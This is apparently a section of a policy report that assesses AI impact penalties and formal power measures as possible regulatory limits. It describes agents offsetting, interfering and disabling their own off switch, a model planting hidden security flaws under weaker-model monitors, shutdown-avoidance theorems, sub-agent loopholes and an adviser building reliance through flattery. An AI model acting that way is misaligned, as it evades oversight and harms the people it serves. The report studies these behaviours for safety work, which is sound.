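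total reward = reward for the task − β × d(current state; baseline state)

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment. The formula compares a state with a baseline state, where d is the distance between the two and β sets how much that distance matters. The penalty should outweigh the few seconds an agent saves by walking through the vase. An agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

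Designers subtract d, the measure of how much the agent has changed the world, from its reward, whereas a regulator would set a limit on d. A limit works only if two assessors get the same d, which depends on the baseline and distance measure they choose.

### A world in which nobody turned the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI was never turned on. They write the AI's overall goal as U = u − μR, where u is its ordinary goal, R is the penalty and μ is the penalty's weight. The comparison makes sense only if there is some chance that the AI stays off, so they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that occasionally blocks it. X is the event that the signal gets through.

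Because every action has endless small effects, they describe the world by a long list of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds count as the same if all the listed values match. If V is one possible set of values, one version of the penalty is

R = the largest value, over every V, of |P(V if X) − P(V if not X)|

Suppose the only fact on the list is whether a rival shop closes within the year. If the chance is 10 percent without the agent and 35 percent with it, R is 0.25. A real list would need millions or billions of facts, so that a powerful AI could not gain much control without changing the probability of some of them.

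Using probabilities keeps unpredictable effects out of the score. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who then decides a very close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted its direction, so the AI's choice of breakfast barely changes the probability of either result.

Armstrong and Levinstein list several weaknesses in their proposal. The AI calculates R with its own model of the world, so a change to that model could change the penalty. The penalty's weight, μ, is also hard to choose. They consider starting with a weight so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it gradually, but a small reduction might take the AI straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe setting in between, because the mere news that the AI has acted could affect the world.

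### Three baselines

Later researchers have mostly worked with simpler baselines. One is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began, which works well if only the agent can change anything. Krakovna and colleagues showed how it can fail otherwise, using a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. An agent whose task is to cross the room takes the dish off the belt, because it would lose points if the dish disappeared, even if the customer ate it. The researchers call this behaviour interference. Under the same baseline, a shop agent would have a reason to stop customers from closing their own accounts.

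The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another simulation, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. In this behavior, called offsetting, an agent undoes the benefit of its own task to lower its impact score.

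The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the current state. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe, but an agent driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing for a moment. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash as well.

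### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure distance by how many states the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state s from state x, written R(x; s), is 1 if the agent can certainly get from x to s and 0 if it never can. Relative reachability is the average loss:

d = (1 ÷ number of states) × the sum over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose ten states describe a customer database, all reachable as long as the agent leaves the database alone. If the agent deletes it without a backup, only four remain reachable. Each of the six lost states adds 1 to the sum, so d = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.

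Suppose another assessor describes the same business with just two states, "shop open" and "shop closed". The shop can still open and close after the deletion, so both states remain reachable and d = 0. Both assessors calculated d correctly, but they used different sets of states.

A backup also changes the score. In the simple version above, a reversible deletion scores zero. Another version multiplies a state's reachability by a fixed factor for each step needed to reach it. With a factor of 0.99 and a backup that takes ten steps to restore, the deletion would score about 0.06 if the lost states had been at most one step away before.

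The averaging matters because an earlier measure, unreachability, captures only whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. In a simulation where the agent had to push a box out of its way, the unreachability penalty didn't stop it from pushing the box into a corner, where it would be stuck. The relative reachability penalty did, because a box in a corner makes more states unreachable.

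### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and others proposed, replaces states with goals. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. Qᵢ(a) is the best total the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. With a₀ as the action of doing nothing,

penalty = the sum over all goals i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a₀)|

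Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 each before an action, and doing nothing would leave them there. After the action they are worth 14 and 9. The penalty is

|14 − 10| + |9 − 10| = 5.

These units are arbitrary, so designers usually divide by the total for doing nothing, 10 + 10 = 20, which gives a scaled penalty of 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. Krakovna and colleagues' version of the formula averages over goals, which would give 2.5. A legal limit would have to specify which of the three figures it applies to.

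Most of the 5 comes from the goal that became easier. Opening a marketplace account, for example, might make it easier to sell goods and slightly harder to answer every message on time. If the formula counted only losses, as relative reachability does, the penalty would be 1. Counting gains is useful to a regulator who worries about agents that gather abilities, but it also penalizes an agent for making an improvement. The formal definitions of power in the next section are closely related to this calculation.

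Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in grid worlds, small simulations in which an agent moves between squares. With the stepwise baseline, agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility avoided interference, offsetting and pushing a box into a corner. In another test, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, it did so when the measure penalised only losses, but not when it also penalised gains.

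These results show that the formulas can work in very small worlds where the designer knows every state. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other state. A database of 1,000 records, each either present or deleted, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with over 300 digits. One suggestion for larger environments is to use a sample of representative states.

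### How the scores go wrong

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but makes delayed effects hard to detect. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the end of that step. When it breaks a few steps later, the baseline includes the breakage too. The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after doing nothing, with the agent idle afterward in both. A shop agent that schedules a database to delete itself at the end of the month would then incur the penalty on the day it sets the schedule.

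*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out a flaw in this remedy. Because the simulated agent stays idle after its first move, the formula can account for that move but never for the ones that should follow it, such as the landing after a jump. The paper also argues that some offsetting is desirable. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping lets in wind that will knock over a vase unless the door is closed. The formula penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. The paper considers it an unsolved problem to choose a baseline that allows only the useful kind of offsetting.

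The choice of states and goals can also make a harmful act look mild. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces plenty of harmless oxygen. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell a more extreme case, in which an AI notices that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human counts as trivial by comparison.

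Naiff and Goel also review a loophole in measures that penalise an agent for becoming more capable. The agent can build a second agent that it doesn't control, and the second agent's gains won't count towards the first agent's score. The control test from earlier in this report would also miss these gains, but attribution to the deployer would count them. Armstrong and Levinstein add that many low-impact AIs may together have a large impact, which is the same problem as 25 sub-agents that each stay below a cap.

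### Adjusting the penalty while the agent works

Attainable utility preservation has three further practical problems. It requires calculating the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, there is no reliable method for choosing the weight of the penalty, and it gives no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) addresses all three.

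They replace the auxiliary goals with overseers. An overseer can be anything that gives each proposed action a number, including a weaker AI model. The penalty Δ is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between their score for the action and their score for a cautious default action. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each decision the weight λ changes:

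new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1 and records whether something bad happened, α is the rate of bad outcomes the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, a bad outcome with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285, and a clean decision lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 clean decisions to cancel one bad one, which matches the accepted rate of one in twenty.

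The main experiment used 300 real software problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with different amounts of effort. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing it with four random files from the project. The least thorough patch, which never contained a planted flaw, was the default.

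| Rule for choosing a patch | Sabotaged patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Overseers, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Overseers, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of sabotage close to the target, but with a 5 percent target, the agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than it would have by always choosing the default. The researchers also tested the method on two text adventure games in which the player can lie, steal or betray. In one game, a 10 percent target cut the rate of violations from 21.5 to 10.9 percent, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In the other, the same target cut the rate from 30 to 8.2 percent, and the agent kept 76 percent of the reward.

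A third experiment compared the method with attainable utility preservation at a fixed weight. The agent had to cross a grid where wildlife was dense in summer and sparse in winter. It caused harm at almost the same rate in both cases, on about 22.5 percent of steps, but earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. The fixed weight made the agent wait too long in winter, when there was little to harm.

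#### What the guarantee covers

Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average loss over the first n decisions:

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀) ÷ η + 1) ÷ n

Here λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always takes the default. If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 3, η is 0.3 and α is 5 percent, the average loss is at most 8.7 percent after 300 decisions and 5.1 percent after 10,000. These bounds hold for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary picked.

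The proof assumes that the default never causes a loss, that every other action receives some penalty from the overseers, and that the number of states and actions is finite. The controller must also learn the true loss after each decision. Bounded delays and random errors in reporting this loss loosen the limit by an amount that shrinks over time, but errors that are consistently in one direction can leave a permanent gap.

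In the software experiment, the researchers knew which patches they had sabotaged, so the controller always received the right answer. Nobody running an agent on live systems has a list of sabotaged patches. In the text games, a model labelled the violations, and the default was the action with the fewest violations. The loss counted only violations above that minimum, so the default had zero loss by construction.

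Even when every condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average loss. An agent that destroys one hospital's records in 300 decisions has a loss rate of 0.33 percent, which is below a 1 percent target. The guarantee also doesn't limit the total number of violations. At a rate of 5 percent, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions can cause 500 violations. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suitable for very rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions.

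### Limiting sequences of actions

Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, rejects impact measures as a basis for regulation in *Position* because nobody can define or observe the full state of the open-ended environments where agents work. Osogami would instead regulate the sequence of actions that an agent takes on its own, because the developer decides which actions the agent can take and each one is visible when the agent takes it.

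The simplest such rule limits how many actions agents may take in a row. They may take T actions once there is enough evidence that any sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk. A new sequence can start after a human steps in. When several agents work together, the limit applies to the number of actions in the single graph that their actions form. Thresholds for training computation follow similar reasoning, where good experience with models trained using 10²⁴ operations is a reason to permit 10²⁵.

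This is a step limit, and so an input limit, but it improves on ordinary step limits by requiring evidence for the number and by counting the actions of cooperating agents together. Its weakness is that it assumes every single action is harmless because developers can leave out the harmful ones. A shop agent may need permission to delete records, for instance when customers ask to be removed, and deleting the whole database may take only one command.

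Osogami also expects the starting state to matter little in practice, since some systems settle into the same pattern wherever they begin. This fails for irreversible changes, such as deleting a database that has no backup. Gathering the evidence would also be difficult, because an agent with 20 possible actions has about ten trillion possible ten-action sequences, and testers could try only a tiny sample.

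Osogami presents the length limit as a baseline for further research. Several questions remain open, including what counts as one action, how to make agents stop at the limit, and how to handle agents that cooperate by chance. What counts as one action would matter most in court, because the limit would restrict very little if a script that sends 10,000 requests counted as one action.

### Applying the five tests

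| Quantity | Exact definition | Visible in records | Leads to agent and deployer | Same figure twice | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from a world without the AI | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Relative reachability | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Attainable utility | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Rate of bad outcomes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
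| Length of the action sequence | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

The formulas for relative reachability and attainable utility are exact once someone has specified the states, the goals, the baseline and the scaling. A regulator could specify these for one narrow kind of system, but a list of states written for an online shop would be useless for a hospital.

The larger problem is that records can't provide the evidence these measures need. A bank statement shows what happened, but reachability and attainable utility are predictions about what an agent could do next, and inaction baselines describe what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Two assessors would need the same simulator to get the same figure.

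Attributing a change to an agent is easy when only one agent acts, but harder when several do. Suppose a database has two copies, and one agent deletes the first copy before another deletes the second. Under the stepwise baseline, the first agent scores 0, since the data still exists, and the second scores 0.6 for the loss of the data. Under the inaction baseline, both score 0.6, because the data would have survived if either had done nothing, so their scores add up to twice the damage.

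The score is also easy to manipulate. If assessors use a sample of representative states, a deployer could expand it from ten states to 100 by adding 90 that the deletion doesn't affect, and the score would fall from 0.6 to 0.06. Similarly, a rate of bad outcomes falls whenever an agent takes more harmless steps.

The formulas can still be useful to a deployer, who can choose the states and run the simulator without having to convince a court. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent with a high score should ask its designer for feedback. A rule requiring this would be closer to a duty of care than to a fixed limit on the score.

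### Counting irreversible changes

A logged count of irreversible changes to systems the deployer does not own is a narrower measure that does better on the tests. It borrows from unreachability, which gives 1 for any change that nobody can undo. If an assessor scores each record separately this way and adds the scores, a hundred broken vases count as 100.

A count of the changes an agent makes should treat each record, file or setting as one unit, because counting commands would make the deletion of 5,000 records a single change. The count excludes changes to the deployer's own systems, including any it rents, for as long as it rents them. If a shop's agent deletes the shop's customer database, the count therefore leaves out that loss, which mainly hurts the owner, who could have kept a backup.

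"Irreversible" is the hardest word. Whether somebody could have restored a record is a matter for experts to argue about, but whether somebody did restore it is a fact with a date. The rule could presume that a change is irreversible unless the record is back in its earlier condition within, say, seven days. The system's owner could also confirm in writing that it wants to keep the change. That gives

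count = records changed on other people's systems − records restored in time − changes the owners accept

Suppose the shop agent tidies a supplier's product catalogue and deletes 40 entries. The supplier restores 25 from a backup the next day and confirms that 5 were duplicates it is glad to lose. The count is 40 − 25 − 5 = 10.

The rule should also exclude orders, payments and messages that go through the channels a service offers for them. An agent can't unsend an email or cancel an order that has already shipped, so without this exclusion the shop would exceed almost any limit in its first week. Other limits suit these actions better, such as a cap on money or on the number of people an agent's messages reach.

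This definition avoids most of the trouble with baselines. It compares each record with its state just before the agent changed it, so nobody has to simulate a world without the agent. Changes that other people make don't count, so the measure gives the agent no reason to interfere with them. An agent can lower its count only by getting the record restored or getting the owner to accept the change.

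On the five tests, the definition is exact once the unit, period and exclusions are written down. An inspector can check a change by comparing the agent's log with the affected system's log, since both should show it. Two assessors with the same logs should agree, except about unusual records. The deployer is easy to identify from its own log, but much harder to identify if the agent used a stolen account and only the victim has a record. Using a stolen account in this way is also the easiest way to cheat, so the count should cover every agent the deployer runs, and a gap in the log should count against the deployer.

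The count treats all records as equal, although a medical history matters more than a customer's favourite colour. Separate limits for different kinds of record, like the tiers for credentials, would help. Delayed effects would still be a problem, because changing one setting may bring down a service a month later, while the log would contain only that one change.

Reading and copying don't count, because they leave the system unchanged. The private code that the agents downloaded from Hugging Face would have added nothing to their count, so this limit would have to work alongside the cap on credentials.

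## Measuring an agent's power with formal definitions

An agent that copies an administrator's password can do far more than before, even though it has changed nothing on anyone's system. Alignment researchers have tried to measure this power as a number, defining it formally as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals from a given situation. If the number were reliable, a regulator could cap it directly instead of capping money, accounts, credentials and computing power separately.

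### The definition of POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known formula, called POWER. It is closely related to attainable utility preservation, but it measures what the agent could achieve rather than how much an action changes that.

The formula treats the world as a finite list of states. A goal is a rule that gives each state s a value R(s), and the agent collects the value of every state it visits. Later rewards count for less. A reward one step away counts for γ times its value and a reward two steps away for γ² times, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. V(s) is the highest total the agent could collect starting from s. Then

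POWER(s) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × the average, over possible goals, of V(s) − R(s)

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that value. The factor at the front converts a total into an average per step, since totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. To average over goals, someone must also supply a distribution that specifies how likely each goal is.

Suppose an agent at a junction can enter any of three end states and then stay there for good. An agent in a corridor can enter only one. Each end state has a value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and none depending on the others. The best plan at the junction is to enter the most valuable end state. If its value is m, then V(s) − R(s) is γm ÷ (1 − γ), and the factor at the front reduces this to m. POWER is therefore the average value of the best end state. For n end states, that average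 is n ÷ (n + 1), so

junction: 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75
corridor: 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

These figures are the same for every γ. POWER levels off quickly as the number of available end states grows. An agent with 100 end states to choose from scores 0.990 and an agent with 1,000 scores 0.999, so a cap on POWER would barely distinguish between them.

The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of numbers will win. Turner and colleagues offer a variant that uses the best plan the agent knows. In one of their examples, an agent that could reach five end states, with uniformly distributed values, would score 0.5 while it acts at random, 0.75 once it knows how to reach three of them, and 0.83 once it knows how to reach all five. An owner who moved a shop agent to a better model could therefore raise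 its power without changing the ledger. This counts in the variant's favour, because a better model probably can do more with the same accounts. But to calculate the score, an assessor would have to find out which plans the agent knows.

### What the theorem requires

Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options than another usually has more POWER if its options include a copy of the other state's options. The example meets this condition because swapping the labels of the corridor's end state and one of the junction's end states turns the corridor's only route into one of the junction's routes. Routes that are never the best choice for any goal don't matter.

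"Usually" has a technical meaning here. Any distribution over goals can be shuffled by changing which states get which values. The theorem guarantees that, across all these shuffled versions, the junction beats the corridor in at least as many as the reverse.

Predicting what agents will do requires further conditions. The best plan favours the junction under most shuffled versions of a goal only if the agent has no other way into the places that the junction and the corridor lead to. Another result covers agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. Under most shuffled goals, these agents favour options that leave them more places to settle, so they avoid shutdown, which designers often model as a single end state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possible endings open.

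The best plan does not always lead to the state with the most POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two states, one with a POWER of 3/4 and the other with 2/3. Under uniform values, the lower-POWER state is the best choice two thirds of the time, because the higher-POWER state is a detour for most goals. Their theorems cover only optimal plans in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. They expect the main conclusions to extend further, but they only conjecture that agents following such plans will gather resources at other agents' expense. They also say the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

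### Whose goals go into the average

Now suppose the corridor's end state is always worth 0.9, while the three beyond the junction have values spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. The best of the three is worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 on average. The junction's POWER falls to 0.6 and the corridor's rises to 0.9, so the corridor now scores higher even though an agent there has no choice.

The theorem still holds. The fixed value of 0.9 could belong to any of the four end states. In three of the four shuffled versions it lies beyond the junction, which then scores 0.9 against 0.4 for the corridor. But an assessor can't infer from this three-to-one majority which version describes the agent they are assessing.

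Thorstad bases his criticism on this gap. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to being one. If the options also include blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle the four values make a crime the best option. Adding these options doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same applies to an AI system that learned its values from reasonable but imperfect training.

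His other example, Dreamland, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. With enough of these states, the theorem implies that most shuffled goals favour Dreamland. Either designers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case we can learn little about behaviour from counting states.

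For a regulator, Dreamland mainly shows that POWER, like relative reachability, depends on how an assessor divides the world into states. If the values of end states are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, shutdown scores 0.5 when it is treated as one end state. When it is split into nine, one for each way of counting sheep, it scores 0.9, which is higher than the junction's score.

Tarsney argues that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals, which supports the same conclusion. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) cites both philosophers when it describes the assumed distribution as the weak point of these theorems.

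Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. Their results hold for any distribution over goals, including one in which the agent's goal is known exactly, so they don't assume uniform values. They also concede that counting every shuffled version of a distribution equally is a choice, that some versions are more likely than others, and that designers try to specify good goals. They answer that it may still be hard to find a goal that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. That seems right, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

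A regulator has a better reply to the objection about prediction, because it doesn't have to predict what an agent wants in order to set a cap. The law could fix one distribution for everybody, and POWER would then measure what an agent could do under that published convention. The reversal would remain, since whoever chose between uniform values and a fixed 0.9 would also be choosing which agent broke the limit. The CFTC makes comparable judgements when it estimates how much wheat sellers could deliver, but it is estimating an actual amount of wheat in warehouses.

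### Empowerment

Empowerment avoids goals altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to future states:

empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between actions and later states

Mutual information is the number of bits an observer learns about the action by seeing the outcome. "Largest possible" means that the agent chooses its actions in whatever pattern would tell the observer most. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Three outcomes give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and one outcome gives log₂ 1 = 0. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. An agent with two buttons, each of which produces the other button's result 10 percent of the time, has about 0.53 bits instead of 1.

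The junction therefore scores 1.58 bits and the corridor 0, regardless of how valuable the end states are. But empowerment gives every distinguishable outcome the same weight, so an agent that can set a web page's background to any of 16,777,216 colours scores 24 bits, while an agent that can only choose whether to empty a company's bank account scores 1 bit.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an AI system that tries to increase a person's empowerment can leave that person unable to reach their goals. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. The AI system can unlock either a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals or the controls that reach them. The switches give the person 9 bits of empowerment and the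 useful controls about 3.7, so the system unlocks the switches and the person can't reach any of the goals.

Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead the assessor looks. Turner and colleagues show a small environment where its value depends on whether that number is odd or even, so it never settles on one value as the number grows. They also show two environments with equal empowerment, although the agent can control more of the future in one of them.

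### Scoring the power that people keep

Some recent work measures how much power people keep when an AI system acts around them. An outcome limit based on such a measure would set a minimum on the power of the people affected instead of a maximum on the agent's power.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count roughly how many goals a person could attain:

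a person's power = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of (chance of attaining the goal)^ζ

Each chance is the person's probability of success if they pursued that goal, so nobody has to know what the person currently wants. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable success, and the paper uses 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, each achievable with 50 percent probability, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

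Suppose the owner of the online shop can export her customer list, change payment processor, cancel a supplier or close the shop, and is sure to succeed at whichever she tries. Counting only these four goals, her power is log₂(4 × 1²) = 2 bits. Then the agent changes the passwords, and each attempt succeeds only half the time. Her power falls to log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits, although the shop's balance is the same and she still owns everything.

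To calculate the chances, the AI system needs a model of how people behave. The 2025 paper assumes that people act partly from habit and partly from imperfect reasoning, and that they expect the worst action the AI has not promised to avoid. Heitzig and Potham say that they chose this last assumption because it gives the AI a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons and keeping to the labels, and not because it is realistic. That makes sense for their purpose of giving AI systems something beneficial to increase, but an inspector needs an accurate figure, and a model in which people expect the worst would produce the wrong one. The paper also derives algorithms for computing the measure and describes what an AI system that increased it would do in typical situations.

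#### The axioms

The follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), starts from axioms, which are conditions that any measure should meet. Seven concern a person's power. For example, renaming goals or adding an unattainable goal must not change a person's power, and their total power across two unrelated situations must be the sum of their power in each. Shifting ability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase their power. The paper proves that the seven axioms together imply the formula above, with ζ greater than 1, apart from the choice of unit.

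The proof is weaker for the chance of attaining a single goal, because six further axioms still allow a family of functions. Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest, a probability that shrinks the longer the person has to wait.

The proof shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the formula, but the axioms are open to argument. If names don't matter, the owner's ability to change the shop's font counts as much as her ability to close the shop. A list that divides "change the design" into twenty separate goals would also hide the loss of something important.

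The paper adds people together so that gains for the powerful can't easily hide losses for the weak:

combined power = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × power)

With ξ = 1, a value suggested in the 2025 paper, two people with 3 bits each have a combined power of 2. If one rises to 5 bits and the other falls to 1, their sum is still 6 bits, but combined power drops to about 0.91. This sensitivity to unequal power is attractive for a law about disempowerment. So far it is only theoretical, because Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale estimation and testing against real data to a companion paper.

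### An adviser that can only talk

An agent can reduce people's power without holding anything of theirs. Oberman models an AI adviser that can act only through the person who reads its messages. A fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and the rest is what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes from round to round:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly a message builds it, for instance by flattery. With δ = 0.02 and η = 0.1 in every round, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice in about 60 percent of what they do after ten rounds. The figure levels off at about 83 percent.

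Oberman sets four conditions for an admissible measure of power in this setting.

1. It must not depend on a distribution over goals, because the person has one set of preferences.
2. It must track the ability to make outcomes different, not how good the available outcomes already are.
3. It must be zero when the messages have no effect, and must match the power of an agent that acts directly when the person always complies.
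4. It must allow a subtraction that gives a single figure for the power lost.

POWER fails the first condition by definition. It also fails the second, because an agent in the corridor scored 0.9 without being able to change anything. He says empowerment fails the fourth.

His own measure of a person's power is the value they can guarantee no matter what the adviser says. Suppose taking the train home is worth 1 to a person, and the worst advice would send them somewhere worth 0. If ε is 0.6, they can guarantee only 0.4 on average. The adviser's power is the largest change it could make to what would have happened without it.

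Oberman proves that a higher ε never increases what the person can guarantee if the adviser's messages can recommend anything the person could do. He also finds that the adviser's best strategy depends on how long the relationship lasts. In one worked example, an adviser that earns approval in each round never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, but does in sessions of sixteen. An externally set cap on influence limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose, and resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but neither restores what the person has already lost.

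These are mathematical results about a deliberately simple model in which a person either obeys a message or ignores it. The model leaves out people who read the message and form a different plan.

An assessor couldn't determine ε from a log of advice and actions either. A driver who takes the recommended turn might have taken it anyway, so the assessor would need to observe the same kind of driver without the advice. Counting how many people an agent's messages reach avoids this difficulty, but it can't show whether anyone followed the messages.

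### A floor calculated from logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure that a deployed system's logs could supply. They call it goal revelation, and it is the amount that somebody watching an interaction could learn about which goal the person was pursuing. If a system ignores what people ask for, the outcomes reveal nothing about their goals. Revelation is hard to measure directly, but the paper proves a minimum for it:

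revelation ≥ p × log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

Here p is the share of interactions in which the person attains the goal they pursued, and q is the share of goals on a fixed list that an interaction satisfies on average, whether or not anyone wanted them. Chance alone would give a success rate of q.

Suppose an agent handles customer requests for the shop, and an inspector uses a list of eight possible requests, such as a refund, a change of address or a conversation with a human. In January the agent grants the customer's actual request 90 percent of the time, and the average conversation satisfies 1.2 of the listed requests. So p = 0.9, q = 1.2 ÷ 8 = 0.15, and the minimum is about 2.02 bits out of a possible 3. By June p has fallen to 0.5 while q is unchanged, and the minimum is about 0.49 bits. A random sample of 400 conversations would estimate a p of 0.9 with a standard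 error of about 1.5 percentage points, so an inspector could easily detect a fall of this size.

The formula can give a high score to an agent that never does what customers ask. Suppose customers want either a refund or an exchange, and the agent always does the opposite of what they request. Nobody gets what they want, so p = 0, while q = 1 ÷ 2. The minimum is then 1 bit, the highest possible score for two goals, because anyone who sees the outcome can work out the request. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove in general that swapping goals in this way leaves revelation unchanged. An inspector should therefore check that p is well above q before looking at the number of bits. For most purposes, p and q are the more useful figures.

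Because p is an average, it can also be high when one request is always blocked. If seven of the eight requests succeed 95 percent of the time and the request to speak to a human never succeeds, p is still 0.83. The theorem assumes that all goals on the list are equally likely, so the inspector would have to sample the same number of conversations for each request. Otherwise, customers asking where their parcel is would make up most of the sample.

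#### What the simulations covered

A theorem establishes the minimum calculated from logs, and it holds for any finite list of goals, including goals that overlap. According to the paper's disclosure, Claude did the mathematical derivations, other AI instances searched them for errors, and the human authors take full responsibility. An outside check of the proof would be sensible before a regulator relies on it.

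The simulations in the paper tested a related minimum, which comes from the formula for individual power and requires goals that don't overlap. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions, five possible outcomes and one move. As the theory predicts, the minimum never exceeded revelation, and revelation never exceeded empowerment, in any of the 50,000 states. They averaged 0.27, 0.50 and 0.59 bits, respectively. But the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in only 57.8 percent of environments, even though the design excluded both switches that serve no goal and swapped outcomes. None of the data came from real users or a deployed system.

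### Which of these a regulator could calculate

| Measure | Exact definition | Visible in records | Leads to agent and deployer | Same figure twice | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Empowerment | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Goal attainment, 2025 and 2026 versions | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Guaranteed value under advice | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
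| Minimum revelation, from logs | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |

POWER and empowerment do badly for the same reasons as relative reachability and attainable utility. They depend on a chosen list of states and on predictions that no record contains. POWER also needs a distribution over goals and a value for γ. It would also be hard to attribute a shared ability, such as access to a message board full of credentials, to one agent.

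Measures of human power based on goal attainment have the same problem. The 2026 axioms help by settling the formula, but assessors would still need to agree on a list of goals and a model of how people behave. Measuring the value a person can guarantee under advice removes one source of disagreement, because it needs no distribution over goals. However, it does require the person's preferences. It also requires a comparison with how the person would fare without the adviser, which logs don't record.

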